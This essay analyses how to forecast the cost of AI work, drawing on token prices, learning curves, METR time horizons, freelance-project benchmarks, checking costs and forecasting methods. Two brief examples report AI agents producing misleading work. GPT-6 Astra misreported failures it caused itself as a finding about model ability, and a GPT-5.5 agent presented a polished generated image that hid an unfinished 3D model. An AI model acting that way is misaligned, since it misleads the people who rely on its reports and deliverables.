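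The hosts do not pay to train the models, however, and training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If a model earns most of its market share in a few months, its developer has little time to recover that money. A price that covers only the electricity and the chips may be below the full cost of supplying the model, and it could fall more slowly if investors wanted their money back.

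### Choosing a measure of experience

All of these studies plot price against time, so the thirteenfold rate is a Moore's-law forecast. Wright's law would need a measure of producers' experience, and AI has several candidates. Companies might learn by serving tokens, as Boeing learned by building bombers. The relevant experience might instead be the computing power they use, much of which goes into training and experiments, or the research itself.

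Zhang and colleagues report that OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026, which is growth of about 36-fold a year, or 5.2 doublings. When output grows steadily, cumulative output grows at the same rate. A thirteenfold fall in price is 3.7 halvings. Dividing 3.7 by 5.2 gives an illustrative experience exponent α of 0.72, and hence a learning rate of 1 − 2^(−0.72), or 39%.

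Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a page of its recent findings, gives two other growth rates. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold. These can stand in for the cumulative use of computing power if use has kept pace with capacity. Combining each with the same thirteenfold fall in price gives very different learning rates:

| Measure of experience | Growth per year | Exponent α | Implied learning rate |
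|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold on OpenRouter | 36-fold | 0.72 | 39% |
| Capacity for running AI agents | 4.6-fold | 1.7 | 69% |
| Computing capacity | 2.6-fold | 2.7 | 84% |

The learning rate also depends on the price measure. For the same OpenRouter tokens, Zhang and colleagues' hedonic index gives a learning rate of 21%, while the average price paid gives less than 4%. The 21% rate is about the same as for airplanes and solar panels.

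Tadepalli's paper allows a similar calculation for research effort. Its central estimate is that each doubling of cumulative research effort produces 1.07 doublings of efficiency, the amount of AI work that a unit of computing power can do. The computing power needed for a given amount of work would then fall by 52% with each doubling of research effort. But the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52 doublings, which corresponds to learning rates from 27% to 83%.

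William Nordhaus's objection to experience curves applies here too, since the 39% learning rate might be an accident of rising demand. Suppose research and better chips alone cut prices thirteenfold a year, demand grows 2.7-fold a year on its own, and each 1% cut in price raises sales by 1%. Sales then grow about 36-fold a year, and a regression still gives a learning rate of 39%.

Zhu and Zhang and colleagues found that the prices of existing models barely change, and that a given level of ability gets cheaper mainly when new models are released. This also suggests that serving tokens is not the main source of learning, since otherwise an existing model should get cheaper as its developer served more of it. The evidence is not conclusive, because a company may lower its costs without lowering its price, or use what it learned from serving one model to design the next.

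Research effort is therefore the most plausible of the three measures, but it is becoming hard to separate from computing power. Tadepalli notes that AI companies already report using their own models to speed up research, so some of the research is now done by running models on chips.

The choice of tokens, computing capacity or research as the measure of experience affects a forecast only when one of them stops growing at its past rate. Suppose growth in computing capacity drops from 2.6-fold to 1.6-fold a year, while tokens keep growing 36-fold because better software gets more of them from each chip. An experience curve based on tokens would still predict a 13-fold fall in price each year, while one based on computing capacity would predict only a 3.5-fold fall. After three years the two forecasts would differ by a factor of about 50.

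## The cost of open-ended tasks completed by AI

A benchmark price covers only the computing that produces an answer. People who order open-ended work, such as a brochure or a research plan, also pay for attempts that fail and for the time somebody spends judging each attempt. The cost per accepted result includes all of this:

cost per accepted result = (k + r) / p

The AI cost of one attempt is k, the cost of checking it is r, and the share of attempts that the user accepts is p. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the user needs 1/p attempts on average and pays k + r for each.

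Suppose a charity has an AI agent write its letters to donors. Each draft costs $10 in computing (k) and $20 in staff time to read (r), and half the drafts are good enough to send (p = 0.5). A usable letter costs (10 + 20)/0.5 = $60. The price of AI at a fixed benchmark score falls about thirteenfold in a year, which would cut k to 77 cents but the cost of a usable letter only to about $41.50. If staff could also use 90% of the drafts, a letter would cost about $23. Even with free computing, a letter would cost r/p, which is $40 at the original acceptance rate. This minimum is like the fixed part of a composite curve, but it falls when p rises or checking gets quicker.

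Reviewing AI output can cost more than running the AI, even when the AI is very good. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran AI models on 21 programming tasks for Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 57 of 63 runs for $146, and its successor, Fable 5.1, succeeded in 58 for $75. The AI cost per solved run fell by about half, from $2.56 to $1.29. If an engineer paid $120 an hour spent ten minutes reviewing each run, the total cost per accepted result would fall only from about $24.70 to $23.

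Their results also show that failures may not be independent. With three runs per task, Fable 5.1 failed five runs in total, including all three runs of one task, which would happen less than 1% of the time if failures were random. A user who kept retrying a task like that could pay indefinitely without getting a solution.

It is often more realistic to try the AI once and have a person do the job if the attempt fails. The expected cost is k + r + (1 − p) · h, where h is what the person charges. If a freelance writer charges $100 a letter, the charity pays $30 + $50 = $80 on average. The AI is worth trying whenever k + r is less than p · h, as it is here, where k + r is $30 and p · h is $50.

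Both formulas hold only if the user judges the drafts correctly. Careless checking makes the AI look cheaper than it is. Suppose the charity's staff are in a hurry and approve one in five of the bad drafts. They now accept 60% of all drafts, so the cost per accepted letter drops from $60 to $50, but one accepted letter in six is bad. If each bad letter loses $300 in donations, the average loss is $50 per accepted letter, and the real cost is $100.

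### The hourly cost of long tasks

AI agents can complete longer and longer tasks, and researchers disagree about whether an hour's worth of that work is getting more expensive. Most of the evidence is based on METR's 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model succeeds at half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing a job that would take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes.

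The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), calculated an hourly rate by dividing the cost of a task at a model's horizon by the length of the horizon. He used a METR chart that plots the horizon each model reaches against the spending allowed per task. Each curve rises steeply and then flattens, so the hourly rate is lowest where extra spending begins to bring diminishing returns. Ord did not use METR's total spending on each model, because METR keeps adding computing until performance stops improving, and sometimes far beyond that point.

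At the task lengths where their hourly cost was lowest, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost much more on tasks near the limit of what they could complete. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task. On tasks of an hour and a half, its full horizon, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time.

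Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, so that METR's trend increasingly shows what AI can do before it is affordable. But the sample was small, and METR had estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from the price of o1, an expensive earlier model. Ord warned that the true costs might be several times lower.

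A critic who replied to Ord used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. Ord's chart shows the spending limit for each task, and part of a model's horizon comes from its successes on tasks much longer than the horizon. To give GPT-5 a horizon of 1.6 hours, the limit has to be high enough to pay for some four-hour tasks, so Ord's method divides the price of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours. In METR's records, the median cost of GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours was about $1.30.

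The critic compared the cost of each successful run with the cost of having a person do the same task. Near each model's horizon, the median ratio of AI cost to human cost was roughly 3%, and it did not rise as horizons grew from minutes to hours. The horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months whether spending was unlimited or capped at one thirty-second of the human cost, or $3.75 for an hour of the engineer's work.

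This is the better test of whether people can afford AI on the tasks it can do, because it compares the AI and the human on the same work. It has its own bias, since a model may succeed mainly on the cheap tasks of any given length. When the critic included failed runs, the ratio rose for early reasoning models such as o1 and o3, but there was still no upward trend.

Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), also objected that Ord compared only models that were among the best available when they came out, which misses how quickly a given ability gets cheaper afterwards. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, scoring about 27% took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI put the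 general rate at very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At that pace, o3's $350 an hour would fall below the engineer's $120 within about six to eight months.

| Source | Quantity measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | Spending limit needed to reach a horizon, divided by the horizon | Higher for models with longer horizons |
| Ord's critic | Cost of successful runs as a share of human cost for the same tasks | About 3%, with no upward trend |
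| Epoch AI | Cost of reaching a fixed score as new models come out | Falls roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year |

Ord and Epoch AI could both be right, because the newest abilities can get more expensive while each older ability gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern on benchmarks. Ord and the critic contradict each other about the newest models, and the critic's evidence is stronger. Epoch AI's rate may be somewhat too fast for everyday work. Epoch AI notes that small models trained on the output of larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks but seem more brittle elsewhere.

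The table leaves out the cost of checking, which would be most of the total at the critic's prices. At 3% of the human cost, an attempt at a one-hour task costs $3.60. If half the attempts fail, failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, and an engineer spends ten minutes ($20) checking each attempt, then an accepted result costs ($3.60 + $20)/0.5, or about $47, of which checking is 85%.

Horizons are also a poor unit for measuring cost. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual differences between people, would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and any hourly cost would be wrong by the same factor. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*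 (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An extra hour of horizon therefore doesn't represent a constant amount of difficulty.

### The price of a completed task

Zhu indexed the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's price by the tokens it used on a fixed set of tests, holding ability constant. Two versions of the index rise, one by 36% a year from April 2025 and the other by 120% a year from September 2025. The third falls by 38% a year from March 2026.

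Zhu reports twelve 95% intervals for these rates and for their differences from a matched-model index. All twelve include zero, so the data are consistent with either a fall or a rise.

The steepest fall in any of those intervals is 78% a year, slower than the 92% that Roodman found for the cost of a fixed score. This isn't evidence against Roodman's figure, because Zhu's per-task data leave out most of the models that drove the fall. They include only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest way to reach some score in Epoch AI's data. Zhu also had to apply token counts from the summer of 2026 to every earlier month, so the index would not show the saving if a company had shortened a model's answers after its release. Zhu withdrew a per-task result that appeared in an earlier version of the paper.

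Monthly token counts would solve that problem. They still wouldn't show how often customers accept the work or how long they spend checking it.

### Freelance projects that people judge

The Remote Labor Index measures acceptance more directly. It contains 240 freelance projects that professionals have completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and 3D design. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

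The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

These gains reduce the cost of an accepted project more than any plausible fall in token prices would. Suppose a client spends 15 minutes, worth $30, checking each attempt. At an automation rate of 2.5%, the client has to check 40 projects on average to find one that is good enough, which costs $1,200. At 15.8% the checking costs about $190 per accepted project, and at 41.3% about $73. This cost would have fallen more than sixteenfold in 13 months, with each check taking as long as before. The automation rate can't exceed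 100%, so further gains can cut the checking cost at most another 2.4-fold.

The published cost data are limited to spending caps. The Center for AI Safety allowed $50 of AI spending per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. It chose these amounts so that most projects would finish before reaching them, so the caps give only upper limits:

| Model | Spending cap | Automation rate | Most that AI could cost per accepted project | The same with $30 of checking per attempt |
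|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.3% | $600 | $960 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | $950 | $1,140 |

If both models spent their full budgets, Fable 5, the better one, would cost more per accepted project. It would become cheaper once a check cost more than about $61, because the client would check only half as many projects. Expensive checking therefore favours the more reliable model, even at a much higher price per attempt. Fable 5.2 has the highest automation rate, and its tokens cost less than those of its immediate predecessor, Fable 5.1, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

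AI could lower r by doing the checking too, but it doesn't yet do this reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the agent's work. Its developers tuned it on earlier models until its acceptance rate roughly matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%. On newer models, the judge accepted more than twice as many projects as people did. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%.

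At least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted were therefore not good enough. A client who relied on the judge would estimate the cost of an acceptable project at about a third of its true cost. But the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.90), so it can help people choose a model but not decide which work to pay for.

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows why checking is hard. The task was to produce realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and the agent delivered an attractive one. But it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice, and AI agents are still weak at operating 3D software.

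The models succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken professionals longer. Current models could not do some work that takes a person little time, such as transcribing music, but could finish some jobs worth hours of human work in minutes. Time horizons, and any hourly cost calculated from them, are therefore of little use for this kind of work.

### Research work that needs judgement

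Much office work is less clearly defined than a freelance project, which comes with a brief and ends in a finished file. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the same standards as human work. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

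A human colleague who handed in work that scored 65% would have had to revise it. If none of the attempts is acceptable, the success rate p is zero and the formula gives no cost per accepted result. The AI may still save money if a person can repair its work quickly. Suppose a research plan takes an employee ten hours. If the AI's draft takes one hour to read and five to fix, it saves four hours. If it takes eleven hours to fix, starting from scratch would have been faster. We can't tell from a score of 65% which case is more likely, because the missing 35% may be the hardest part.

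Some mistakes are also expensive to find. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who read only the conclusions would have missed the mistake, so r must include the time it takes to check how the AI did the work.

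The overall result was the same for newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and none met the standard for employees. The six included the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks.

The choice of tasks makes this record look somewhat worse than it is. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If an evaluator drops each task that AI learns to do, AI will always fail the tasks that remain. The test is better evidence of what is still hard for AI than of how much of the work AI can do.

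METR ran into a related difficulty with its time horizons. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

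Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* why METR's time-horizon estimates had become so uncertain. METR had few very long tasks, it often had to guess how long a person would take to do them, and the best models could already complete nearly all of its tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, going from the low end of that interval to the high end would take more than a year.

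The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks are slow to mark because evaluators must think about each answer, so part of the difficulty of measuring AI on open-ended work is the cost of review, which a customer also has to pay.

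### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if a computer can check the result automatically, for example by running tests on a program. A plausible reason for the gap is that companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can identify success quickly. In an open-ended task such as choosing a research direction, success becomes clear only years later, if at all.

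Tests by Epoch AI and METR support the claim that a gap exists, as does a comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026). OpenAI and Google have published estimates of the length of task their models can complete in the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's estimate and 41 times as long as Google's. Those extrapolations convert scores on a general capability index into time horizons, so some of the difference may come from the conversion.

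It is harder to show that the gap is growing. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark extrapolations, which fits a growing gap. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds recent acceleration mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. But Naam's comparison covers only five months at one company, METR's judgement tasks are new, and Epoch AI's tests of its own work are only a few weeks apart.

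The Remote Labor Index has the longest record of the tests on real work, and it shows very fast improvement on projects that a computer can't reliably grade. Its automation rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. Over the same period, METR's doubling time implies that time horizons grew about twelvefold. Comparing the two figures doesn't show whether the gap widened, because one is a share of projects and the other is a length of time.

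Freelance projects may also be closer to verifiable tasks than Epoch AI's research plans, because each has a written brief and a professional's version that evaluators can compare with the AI's work. The evidence fits the claim that AI is improving quickly where people can recognise a good result by looking at it, but remains weak where they must judge whether the idea behind the result was worth pursuing. This claim is narrower than that of Kapoor and his colleagues.

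The gap in cost can grow even if the gap in ability doesn't. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time, and each attempt costs $10 at first. A computer checks the first agent's work for free, while a person spends $20 worth of time on each of the second agent's attempts. If the price of AI falls thirteenfold a year and nothing else changes, the costs per accepted result are:

| Years later | Computer checks | Person checks | Ratio |
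|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | $60 | 3 |
| 1 | $1.54 | $41.54 | 27 |
| 2 | $0.12 | $40.12 | about 340 |

After two years, making the AI free would save the second user another 12 cents per accepted result. Raising the acceptance rate from 50% to 90% would save nearly $18, and halving the time needed to check an attempt would save $20.

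## How to forecast AI capability per dollar

"Capability per dollar" can mean the price of a token, the price at fixed performance or the cost per accepted result. In the same year, the first can rise, the second can collapse and the third can barely move, so forecasters need to choose one before they fit a trend. Each meets the four conditions to a different degree:

| Condition | Price of a token | Price at fixed performance | Cost per accepted result |
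|---|---|---|---|
| Constant unit | Constant amount of text, not of work | Yes, unless models have seen the questions | Only if users keep the same standard |
| Carry-over of experience | Mostly into new models | Yes, through better chips and algorithms | Depends on how alike the jobs are |
| Reliable feedback | None about quality | Yes, from an answer key | Depends on who checks |
| Full cost | No | No | Yes, if it counts bad results that users accept by mistake |

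Token prices are easy to record, but they can mislead anyone who wants to know what work will cost. In Zhu's data, existing models got slightly cheaper, but the average list price of the models on sale rose about 7% a year because the mix of models changed. Most buyers care about the cost per accepted result, but nobody has a long record of it. Only the price at fixed performance has both a fairly constant unit and enough history to extrapolate.

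### One year and three years ahead

According to Roodman, the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter since 2023. If that continues, work that costs $100 today will cost 0.53⁴ × $100, or about $7.90, in a year. In three years it will cost 0.53¹² × $100, or about 5 cents.

If the forecaster estimated the rate from 12 quarterly price changes, then m is 12 in the random-walk error formula, K² · (τ + τ²/m), and τ, in quarters, is 4 for a one-year forecast and 12 for a three-year one. The term in parentheses is 5.3 at one year and 24 at three years. Half of the 24 comes from uncertainty about the trend.

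The remaining input is K, the typical quarterly shock. Its value here is an assumption based on other technologies, not a measurement of AI prices. Farmer and Lafond fitted both a straight line and a curve to the relation between a product's rate of improvement and the size of its shocks. For a price that falls 47% a quarter, the straight line gives a K of 0.97 and the curve gives 0.50. Both values extrapolate far beyond the data, since no product in their database improved nearly as fast.

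The forecast below uses a K of 0.50, so the price typically departs from its trend by a factor of about 1.6 in a quarter. As a rough check, the price of a 75% score on the PhD-level science questions should have fallen 45-fold in six quarters at the average rate, but it fell 725-fold, 16 times as much. With a K of 0.50, a typical error over six quarters is a factor of 3.4, so a 16-fold miss would be unusual but possible, while with a K of 0.25 it would be almost impossible. The evidence for the larger value is weak, because Epoch AI chose a striking example and prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score.

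The second row of the table uses the slower decline of 32% a quarter, which Roodman and Bye found for scores that a model had first reached two years earlier. Farmer and Lafond's curve gives a smaller K for a slower decline.

| Quarterly fall | K | Cost of $100 of work after one year | 95% range | After three years | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 0.50 | $7.90 | $0.82 to $76 | $0.05 | $0.0004 to $6 |
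| 32% | 0.35 | $21 | $4.40 to $100 | $0.98 | $0.03 to $28 |

The choice of rate changes the central forecast by a factor of 2.7 after one year and 20 after three. It matters even more for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the work will cost less than $10 in a year. The first row gives a 58% chance of that, and the second gives 17%.

The ranges are very wide but may still be too narrow. If fast quarters for AI prices tend to follow one another, as fast years do for other products, Farmer and Lafond's correction widens the three-year range in the first row from a factor of about 120 in each direction to about 600. Roodman and Bye say that coarser evidence extends the average rate back to November 2021. A record of 20 quarterly changes would narrow the factor of 120 only to about 70, because future shocks would remain.

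The formula also treats price rises and falls alike, but the lowest price for reaching a given score can rise only if a company withdraws a model or raises its price. For the slower rate, the formula gives an upper limit of $104 after one year, so the table shows $100 instead. The lowest price will probably stay flat for a while and then drop when somebody releases a better small model.

For a score that models reached two years ago, the second row is the better forecast because it requires little more than the yearly gains from chips (49%, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*) and algorithms (threefold). Together, those gains would cut the cost of $100 of work to about $1.12 in three years, close to the second row's 98 cents. The first row requires nearly another threefold gain every year from other sources, such as thinner profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the overall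 cost falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, which would bring the $100 down to between 10 and 80 cents in three years.

A score that a model has only just reached needs a different calculation. If its price falls by 66% a quarter at first, and the quarterly decline slows evenly to 32% over two years and then stays there, $100 of work will cost about $2.70 after one year and 6 cents after three. The one-year cost is an eighth of the forecast for the older score, so forecasters should find out how long ago a model first reached a level of performance before they choose a rate.

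### Extrapolation and expert judgement

Someone who dislikes such wide ranges might prefer to ask experts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested how well that works for energy. It compared the actual 2019 costs of six technologies with forecasts as they would have stood in various past years. Some forecasts came from specialists whom researchers had asked to estimate future costs and how uncertain they were. The others came from Wright's law or Moore's law.

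The extrapolations' ranges contained the 2019 costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were closer, although they too were usually too pessimistic. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the extrapolations did, although they had been less accurate about 2019. Such narrow ranges are dangerous for a buyer who plans around the edge of the range.

The test covers one period and a group of related technologies, so *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an article from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, calls for more research. If solar panels, batteries and wind turbines all benefited from the same favourable decade, the six technologies provide fewer than six independent tests. Experts have also erred in the other direction. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear costs were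 too low by about a factor of three for several decades. They list shared information, herding and vested interests among the reasons expert opinion can be biased, but still recommend using it alongside extrapolation.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is the most recent comparison of AI forecasts. It looks back over 18 months and scores Todd's own forecasts along with other people's. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

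Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters, but his forecasts for mathematics were still far too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. He did better on the length of tasks that AI can complete, where most forecasters expected AI to reach the end-of-2026 level about eight months later than it did.

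Todd says many of his forecasts missed because progress had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether it would return to the older, slower rate, so he often forecast something halfway between the two. Extending the recent trend would have worked better. That favours extrapolation, but choosing which trend to extend takes judgement, just as choosing between 47% and 32% does.

Todd's scoring probably makes forecasters look somewhat worse than they were. In an October review, a forecast for the end of 2026 can already have proved too low, but it can't be shown to be too high until the year is over. One of Todd's own forecasts, that leading AI companies would have annual revenue of $225 billion by the end of the year, may yet turn out too high.

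Forecasts for 2025 were closer, but still mostly too low. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, even though the best score had been 2% when the question was written. For a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and AI reached 72.6%. For a test of hacking skills, the median was 20 points too low.

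Neither Meng and colleagues nor Todd tested forecasts of the cost of open-ended work. Meng and colleagues studied energy technologies, which have a physical unit of output, and most of Todd's questions concern test scores, task length or revenue. The closest question to open-ended work concerns the share of work tasks that people do with AI's help, which reached 5.7% by the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. But that share measures how much people use AI, and they may use it for work that they then have to redo. The success of extrapolation elsewhere is a reason to try it on the computing cost of an open-ended task, but not a reason to trust a trend line for the total cost.

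### A procedure for forecasters

Forecasters can apply the four conditions before they see how a forecast turns out:

1. Fix the unit. Write down what an acceptable result is, and check that two people who read the description accept the same results.
2. List the parts of the cost, and extrapolate only the parts that have a record of their own.
3. Ask how somebody will check the results, how long that takes and how many mistakes the checker misses.
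4. Hold back the latest data, forecast them from the earlier data, and compare.
5. Widen the range for each condition that is in doubt, and give no forecast for work that has no constant unit.

Suppose a county archive wants to forecast the cost of transcribing its handwritten letters. The AI costs 50 cents a page, and a human check costs 30 cents a page. The checker rejects one page in ten, and a specialist transcribes each rejected page for $5. The full cost is $0.50 + $0.30 + 0.1 × $5, or $1.30 a page.

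The archive's standard might be to accept a page with at most two wrong words. If two checkers look at the same 50 pages and accept different ones, the standard is too vague and the archive should rewrite it before forecasting.

Only the AI's 50 cents has a price trend to extend. If that price keeps falling 47% a quarter, it will be 4 cents after a year, and the full cost will be 84 cents. If the archive had grouped the checker's time with the AI's price and applied the same rate to both, it would have forecast 56 cents. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers, found the same problem on a larger scale. Different reasonable ways of dividing up the costs produced materially different projections, even with the same learning rate. It is therefore worth running the forecast with more than one division.

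Listing the parts also makes the uncertainty less of a problem. The 95% range for the AI's price after a year covers a factor of more than 90, but the archive's full cost would range only from 80 cents to $1.18. Checking and rejected pages would make up most of that cost, so the archive should put its remaining effort into forecasting those, and it will have to keep its own records to do so.

To test the checker, the archive could add 20 pages with known mistakes to the pile. If the checker finds only 12 of them, the recorded rejection rate and cost are both too low. The archive should repeat the test whenever it changes models, because a better model may make fewer mistakes that are harder to notice.

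Zhu's index of token prices adjusted for ability shows why it is useful to hold back data to test a forecast. The main version of the index fell by about 56% from January to December 2025. Extending that rate would have predicted a further fall of about 40% by July 2026, but the index rose by about 5%. The trend may not have broken, because the estimates are so uncertain that a steady fall of about 2.5% a month would fit both periods. Still, the test gives forecasters good reason not to quote the 2025 rate with much confidence.

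Small choices about the data can have effects of a similar size. Starting the index one month later changes the yearly fall from 40% to 35%. Zhu's first version included August 2026, the only month with prices from a different source, and gave a yearly fall of 52%. The existing models' prices had hardly changed that month, so much of the extra fall came from the change of source. Forecasters should keep the data source constant, as well as the unit.

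Nobody has measured how much a doubtful condition should widen a forecast. A simple starting rule would be to make the range 50% wider on a logarithmic scale for each doubtful condition. With one such condition, a range from half to twice the central forecast would become about a third to 2.8 times. The rule is arbitrary, but forecasters who apply it consistently can find out whether it makes their ranges too wide or too narrow, which they can't do if they widen each range by instinct. Widening doesn't help when the unit doesn't measure the task. If the archive also wants an essay on what the letters mean, it can forecast the cost of the transcription but should say that it has no forecast for the essay.

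### Scoring the conditions in advance

A critic could reply that these conditions can explain any result after the fact, and so predict nothing. If the cost of a task falls as forecast, we can say the conditions held, and if it doesn't, we can say the task was too complex.

The objection is fair when someone judges complexity after seeing the costs. It does not hold if people score the conditions first, record and date the scores, and don't change them. They should base the scores on things they can measure at the start: how often two judges accept the same results, what share of planted mistakes a checker finds, how much of one job's method the next job can reuse, and what share of the total cost the cost record covers. The scorers should not see the cost record.

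In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues did something similar for energy technologies. In 2024 they asked experts to rate how complex each component's design was and how much customisation it needed, then used Malhotra and Schmidt's grid to turn the ratings into ranges of learning rates. The resulting ranges of projected costs overlapped by 83–100% with the actual costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power. They also report that experts are poor at estimating future costs directly but can judge these characteristics reliably, which suggests having experts rate the task and using a model to project costs.

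The result is encouraging, but it doesn't fully answer the critic. As with the original grid, the experts may already have known which technologies had become cheap. Wide ranges are also more likely than narrow ones to overlap with actual costs. And the ratings were meant to predict how fast a cost falls, not whether a forecast of that cost will fail.

A proper test would use tasks whose future costs nobody knows yet. Suppose forecasters choose 40 tasks that people now do with AI, 20 that meet all four conditions and 20 that fail at least one. For each task, they extend the past cost trend by a year and give an 80% range, without any widening. They include tasks they would normally refuse to forecast, because otherwise they could avoid every failure by refusing. If the ranges are right, the costs of about four tasks in each group should fall outside them.

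Suppose that a year later four tasks in the first group have missed their forecasts and 11 in the second. If the conditions made no difference, a gap at least that large in the predicted direction would occur only about 2% of the time, so the result would be evidence that the scores predict misses. If both groups missed equally often, the four conditions would be useless for forecasting, however well they seemed to explain the failures. If the scorers couldn't agree on how to group the tasks, the conditions would be too vague to test.
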